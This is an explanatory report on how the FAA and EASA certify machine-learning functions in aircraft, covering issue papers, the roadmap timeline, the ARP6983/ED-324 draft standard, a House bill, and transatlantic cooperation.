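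In August 2025 the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean for about $225 million. Destinus was concentrating on uncrewed aircraft, mainly for defense, according to AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025). The sale closed by January 2026. Aerospace Testing International reported that Daedalean would continue its civil work while the purchase sped up military uses such as navigation without satellites. Neither account mentions a certificate for PilotEye, although the application was four years old by then.

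None of these sources explains the delay, so the delay is weak evidence that the FAA asked for too much. It does show that the arrival of an issue paper is a poor guide to when a project will finish. An applicant normally first receives the paper at stage 2, when it includes the FAA's position, and the argument over evidence may only be starting.

### What other companies can learn

The FAA doesn't normally publish issue papers, which can contain an applicant's proprietary information, so a competitor can't look up what Collins had to prove. This makes it harder to turn individual projects into general knowledge, which the FAA's policy depends on.

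The Aviation Suppliers Association made a related complaint before the roadmap, when the FAA was drafting an earlier version of its circular. It argued that issue papers that set new standards should go through the same publication and public comment as proposed rules (ASA, 2010). The first conclusion on a new technology is likely to influence the next, although the FAA can answer that each one binds only one applicant. The FAA itself describes issue papers as a valuable reference for later projects.

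The responsible FAA office compares each issue paper with similar ones from other projects, and the agency takes repeated use of an identical paper as a sign that the policy is mature enough to publish. A second applicant may therefore benefit from Collins's work without seeing it, but can't use that work to estimate its own costs before committing to a design.

The FAA relies on special conditions and open technical meetings to share lessons publicly. According to the roadmap, issue papers will produce criteria for individual projects, and "final special conditions" will record those criteria for future projects. This plan is hard to reconcile with the FAA's expectation that existing rules are adequate for learned AI. If they are, the FAA has no grounds for a special condition, and the agreed criteria stay in the issue paper, as they did for Collins.

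The meetings have been more useful. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the bodies writing the draft industry standard, presented it at an FAA meeting that August, and their slides are public. The six characteristics also came out of such meetings. But companies decide what to share. Ford and Bezzecchi and colleagues have published the outline of Collins's evidence, but not how many test cases the FAA accepted or how large an error it allowed. Another company can use the white paper's headings but will have to negotiate its own test numbers and error limits.

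Bezzecchi and colleagues want regulators to publish more detailed issue papers for common uses of AI. This seems feasible because the amount of evidence required is probably less sensitive than a company's network or training data. The FAA's planned certification position papers would serve much the same purpose. However, the agency intends to base them on several issue papers about the same kind of use, so other applicants first have to go through the process that Collins did.

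## Turning project lessons into guidance and rules

An issue paper binds one applicant, and outsiders usually can't read it. The FAA has to put the lesson in general terms and publish it before a second company can start from what the first one learned. The FAA planned to do this in steps, and the table compares the dates in its roadmap with what had appeared by December 2026.

| Step | Purpose | Planned date | Status by December 2026 |
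|---|---|---|---|
| Project issue papers | Settle the evidence for one project | Ongoing | One approved for Collins, one issued for Daedalean |
| Policy statement | Tell applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss certification early | Draft in late 2024 | No trace found |
| Policy memo | List the points from which to start an issue paper | Draft in late 2024 | No trace found |
| Certification position papers | State stable policy for one kind of AI use | Early 2026 | No trace found |
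| Advisory circulars | Give all applicants an acceptable means of compliance, in line with other regulators | None | No trace found |
| Industry standard for learned AI | Set out how to develop and check a model | None | Still a draft in October 2026 |

The FAA may have issued one or both documents even though no trace of them was found. Its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, but that page covers only drafts currently open for comment, and the agency keeps final documents in a separate database. A better clue to whether the drafts were issued is that Bezzecchi and colleagues cited neither one when they compared the American and European approaches in September 2025, nine months after both were due, even though one of the researchers works for Collins.

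In 2024 the FAA chose three kinds of AI use to study: a network that replaces a slow calculation, one that recognizes features in an image for monitoring, and one that perceives the surrounding space. Collins's altitude network is the first kind. A position paper draws on several issue papers, so a position paper on such networks requires other companies to propose similar projects. The FAA can encourage such proposals but not order them. The early-2026 date therefore depended on several similar projects reaching agreement by then, and Collins alone needed more than a year to do so.

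In 2024, the FAA thought that with focused research, it might share methods for highly critical learned AI with other regulators in three to five years. In 2025, it published *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation*, which provides principles and terminology for automation in general and was not one of the roadmap's milestones.

### How a one-off approval becomes a rule

The timeline ends with advisory circulars, which are guidance, so even if the FAA completes every step, an applicant will still be free to propose another way to comply. The roadmap mentions generalizing from projects to "regulatory standards", but it doesn't schedule a rule. It suggests new regulations mainly for learning AI.

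The FAA sometimes turns individual decisions into rules, as in a proposal it published on 26 June 2026. Part 25 of the Federal Aviation Regulations contains the airworthiness standards for large airplanes. When a design doesn't fit them, the FAA may grant an exemption, add a special condition, or find that the design is equally safe by other means. Once it has made much the same decision many times, it can write the result into Part 25 so that later applicants don't have to request one of these decisions. The FAA expects this to make certification cheaper and faster without lowering safety.

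The proposed changes mostly concern cabins and controls. Ryan's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (2026) lists executive interiors, emergency exit lighting, lavatory fire protection, and limits on how far pilots can move certain levers in flight. *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), from the aviation business trade association NATA, adds evacuation, placards and security. Neither source describes a change concerning AI. Comments were due on 25 August, but the FAA extended the period because commenters wanted more time.

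Learned AI is unlikely to reach Part 25 this way soon. Exemptions and special conditions change which requirements apply to a design, so the FAA can add them to the rules when they recur. A means of compliance like the one Collins agreed on does not change the requirements, so if it recurs, it would naturally go in an advisory circular.

### A bill on recurring issue papers

Congress is considering requiring the FAA to take that step. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026), which four members introduced on 12 February, would give the agency 180 days to change its internal order on issue papers. The FAA would have to eliminate recurring papers by converting stable papers on means of compliance into published policy or advisory circulars, and by adding stable special conditions and exemptions to the regulations through annual updates.

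The bill would also require a public plan for improving the issue paper process and a range of expected times for its stages, including the FAA's replies. Companies couldn't sue if the FAA missed those times, but it would have to report to Congress every year on how well it met them and on its progress in creating stable policy.

The House transportation committee approved an amended version of the bill on 15 September 2026, and a Senate version had left committee in July. Ryan (2026) notes in *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill* that the House version has no provisions specific to AI. It mainly covers new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis.

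The bill could still help with AI, though probably not at first, because it applies to "stable" papers and those from a handful of early AI projects would hardly qualify. The plan would also cover approvals of aircraft designs and design changes, so it might leave out Collins's paper, which concerns equipment approved under TSOs. The annual report could help sooner by giving outsiders a regular account of the FAA's progress.

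### The joint industry standard

The FAA can rely on standards bodies for some of the general guidance. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation, with companies, universities and regulators taking part. SAE calls the standard ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The model for this approach is DO-178C, a software standard that both the FAA and EASA accept, so a company can develop its software once for both markets.

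SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the standard's first edition to frozen models trained by supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. That edition covers functions up to DAL C in aircraft with or without a crew, and comparable functions in air traffic systems. If the safety assessment gives a higher level, the applicant can't use the standard. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors.

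Within those limits, the draft gives the model a development cycle of its own. Dmitriev and colleagues had placed training in system design, before the software engineers start work. The committee turns that earlier stage into a process with objectives, which vary with the DAL. For the altitude network, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers draw a boundary around the network and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs. They call this unit a *machine learning constituent*, and they write requirements for it, such as the limit set by the aircraft's ceiling.
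2. They collect flight situations, check their quality, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the network and verify it against the requirements.
4. Software engineers implement the finished network under DO-178C, or hardware engineers do so under the equivalent standard for electronics.
5. The company checks that the network in the aircraft still performs like the one it trained.

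Engineers need the last step because a network trained on a powerful computer may have to run on an avionics processor that represents numbers less precisely. The rounding could change some recommendations even if the code has no mistakes. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can't detect this by checking the software or hardware item alone, so they have to compare the models after integration.

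The committee has repeatedly pushed back its target for finishing the standard. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. An earlier version of the working group's EUROCAE page gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, after a second ballot in March. In October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The reports containing supporting information and worked use cases now have a target of June 2027, so the first users may have to interpret the standard without them.

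### Checking the process or the finished model

The FAA may still not accept the standard once it is published. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency objects that the draft emphasizes how a company develops a model and pays too little attention to the model installed in the aircraft. The FAA would rather see evidence on the six characteristics of the finished model.

The objection has merit because a company can follow and document every step and still produce a poor network. Measurements showed how badly the runway-alignment network in GE's study performed at night, which records of the training procedure would not have shown.

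But measurements can mislead too. Suppose a company records the altitude network's flight situations once a minute and divides them at random between training and testing. Neighboring minutes of the same flight are then in both sets, and the network does well on the test partly because it was trained on almost the same situations. Or suppose the slow calculation that supplies the answers for both sets has a mistake for hot days. The network learns the mistake, and the measured error is close to zero because the test data contain it too. A reviewer may find both problems by examining how the company built its datasets, but would have no reason to suspect either from the test results alone.

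SAE International and EUROCAE argue more generally that a controlled process limits development errors and unintended behavior, with more rigor where a failure would do more harm. They say it fits under existing system standards without changing them. They also reject the idea that the draft neglects results, because a model must meet the performance thresholds and stay within the acceptable errors that the system requirements set.

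The two sides are therefore closer than the dispute suggests. The FAA could accept the standard and still ask for measured results on its six characteristics. They would have to settle how much weight to give each kind of evidence. For a DAL D function, test results can count for most, provided a reviewer has checked where the test data came from. At higher levels, where enough testing is impractical, evidence about development has to count for more. The standard doesn't yet go above DAL C, so it doesn't provide development evidence for the functions where testing is least able to replace it.

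The roadmap also proposed a separate industry standard for *black-box validation*, which judges a model only by its inputs and outputs, for cases where that is adequate. Such a standard would suit the FAA's preference better, but as of 2024 no standards body had taken it on.

### Europe's order of work

EASA began with general guidance rather than individual projects. After its 2020 roadmap, it published concept papers with general objectives for applicants, first for AI that assists people and then for AI that works together with them. The central idea is *learning assurance*, the planned work by which a company shows that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough, including on new inputs.

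While its rules are unfinished, EASA also handles projects one at a time, using special conditions and *certification review items*, its counterpart to issue papers, based on the objectives in the concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that several manufacturers had applied and that the first approvals should come by the end of that year. At first, EASA accepts only frozen models from supervised learning, and none at DAL A or B. Companies in both the US and Europe therefore start with a modest function and negotiate the details, but European applicants have a public list of objectives to negotiate from.

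That list lets a company estimate its costs before it commits to a design, and it gives every applicant the same starting point. But a regulator may ask for something that nobody knows how to supply. One EASA objective requires a *generalization bound*, a limit on how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the data its developers had. EASA's research project MLEAP then had to look for practical ways to establish such bounds. The FAA makes that mistake less likely by working through projects before it writes general requirements, because each requirement has to work for at least one real product first. But the first products may be too simple or too few to support a general requirement, and other companies have little guidance in the meantime.

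The difference is partly legal. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, and aviation rules must take them into account. On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the Act, as EASA (2026) explained to Asia-Pacific regulators. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists people or works with them. The FAA has no comparable law to implement, so it can wait for experience.

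Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on EASA's proposal closed in March, and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September 2026. A second proposal will fit the general specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA had not done so by September.

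In June 2026 EASA released a draft third edition of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic; and advanced automation, where the person responsible may be far away or absent. The FAA has published nothing as detailed on any of these.

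### Pace, consistency and duplicate work

Critics of the FAA's route can point to the missed or unconfirmed dates, but the roadmap made the timing of guidance depend on experience and on industry standards, and the main standard is late. EASA has no final rules either, six years after its first roadmap. The FAA can also be slow when AI isn't the difficulty. The Air Current reported that the agency expected to finish a policy on safety targets for electric air taxis in mid-2026, two years after the draft.

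This defense works for the position papers and advisory circulars, but not for the two drafts due in 2024. The FAA could have asked companies to disclose their use of AI, and listed the points for a first discussion, without waiting for projects to finish. If the memo is still unpublished, the FAA is withholding the help that would be easiest for it to give a new applicant.

Certifying AI project by project risks treating applicants unequally. Two companies with similar networks could end up with different error limits, and neither would know. To keep decisions consistent, the FAA's policy office compares issue papers across projects. The roadmap also refers to a "generic issue paper", on which the FAA planned to train its staff by the third quarter of 2025. A common template should reduce differences between offices. Because the papers are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether this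 is working, but there is no public evidence that unequal treatment has happened.

Bezzecchi and colleagues criticize the project-by-project approach most for duplicating work. They warn that separate approvals could make AI too expensive to use. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which would all have to pay for the duplicate work.

How much a company would have to repeat depends on which regulator it approaches first. The test results and data records should largely carry over. The FAA's interest in expected error and sensitivity corresponds to EASA's interest in generalization and robustness, respectively, and both regulators want data that cover the intended conditions. EASA also asks for explanations that pilots and engineers can use, recordings that help accident investigators, and an ethics assessment, which the FAA's roadmap leaves out. A company that satisfies EASA first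 should therefore have much of what the FAA wants, but one that starts with the FAA may lack the data and training records that EASA expects, which are hard to recreate later.

The FAA and EASA do cooperate. The FAA belonged to the group that helped develop EASA's 2025 proposal, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Both agencies take part in the work on ARP6983/ED-324, and they have promised to make full use of the agreement that lets them rely on each other's findings. They can also remove differences later, as several changes in the Part 25 proposal would bring American rules closer to European ones.

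Companies must still negotiate with a second regulator. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest joint pilot projects, in which both regulators review the same system from the start. They also suggest that each regulator accept the other's issue papers or special conditions. Either step could begin before the general rules are finished. Until then, they advise companies to build their AI components in modules that can meet the stricter of the two regulators' requirements.
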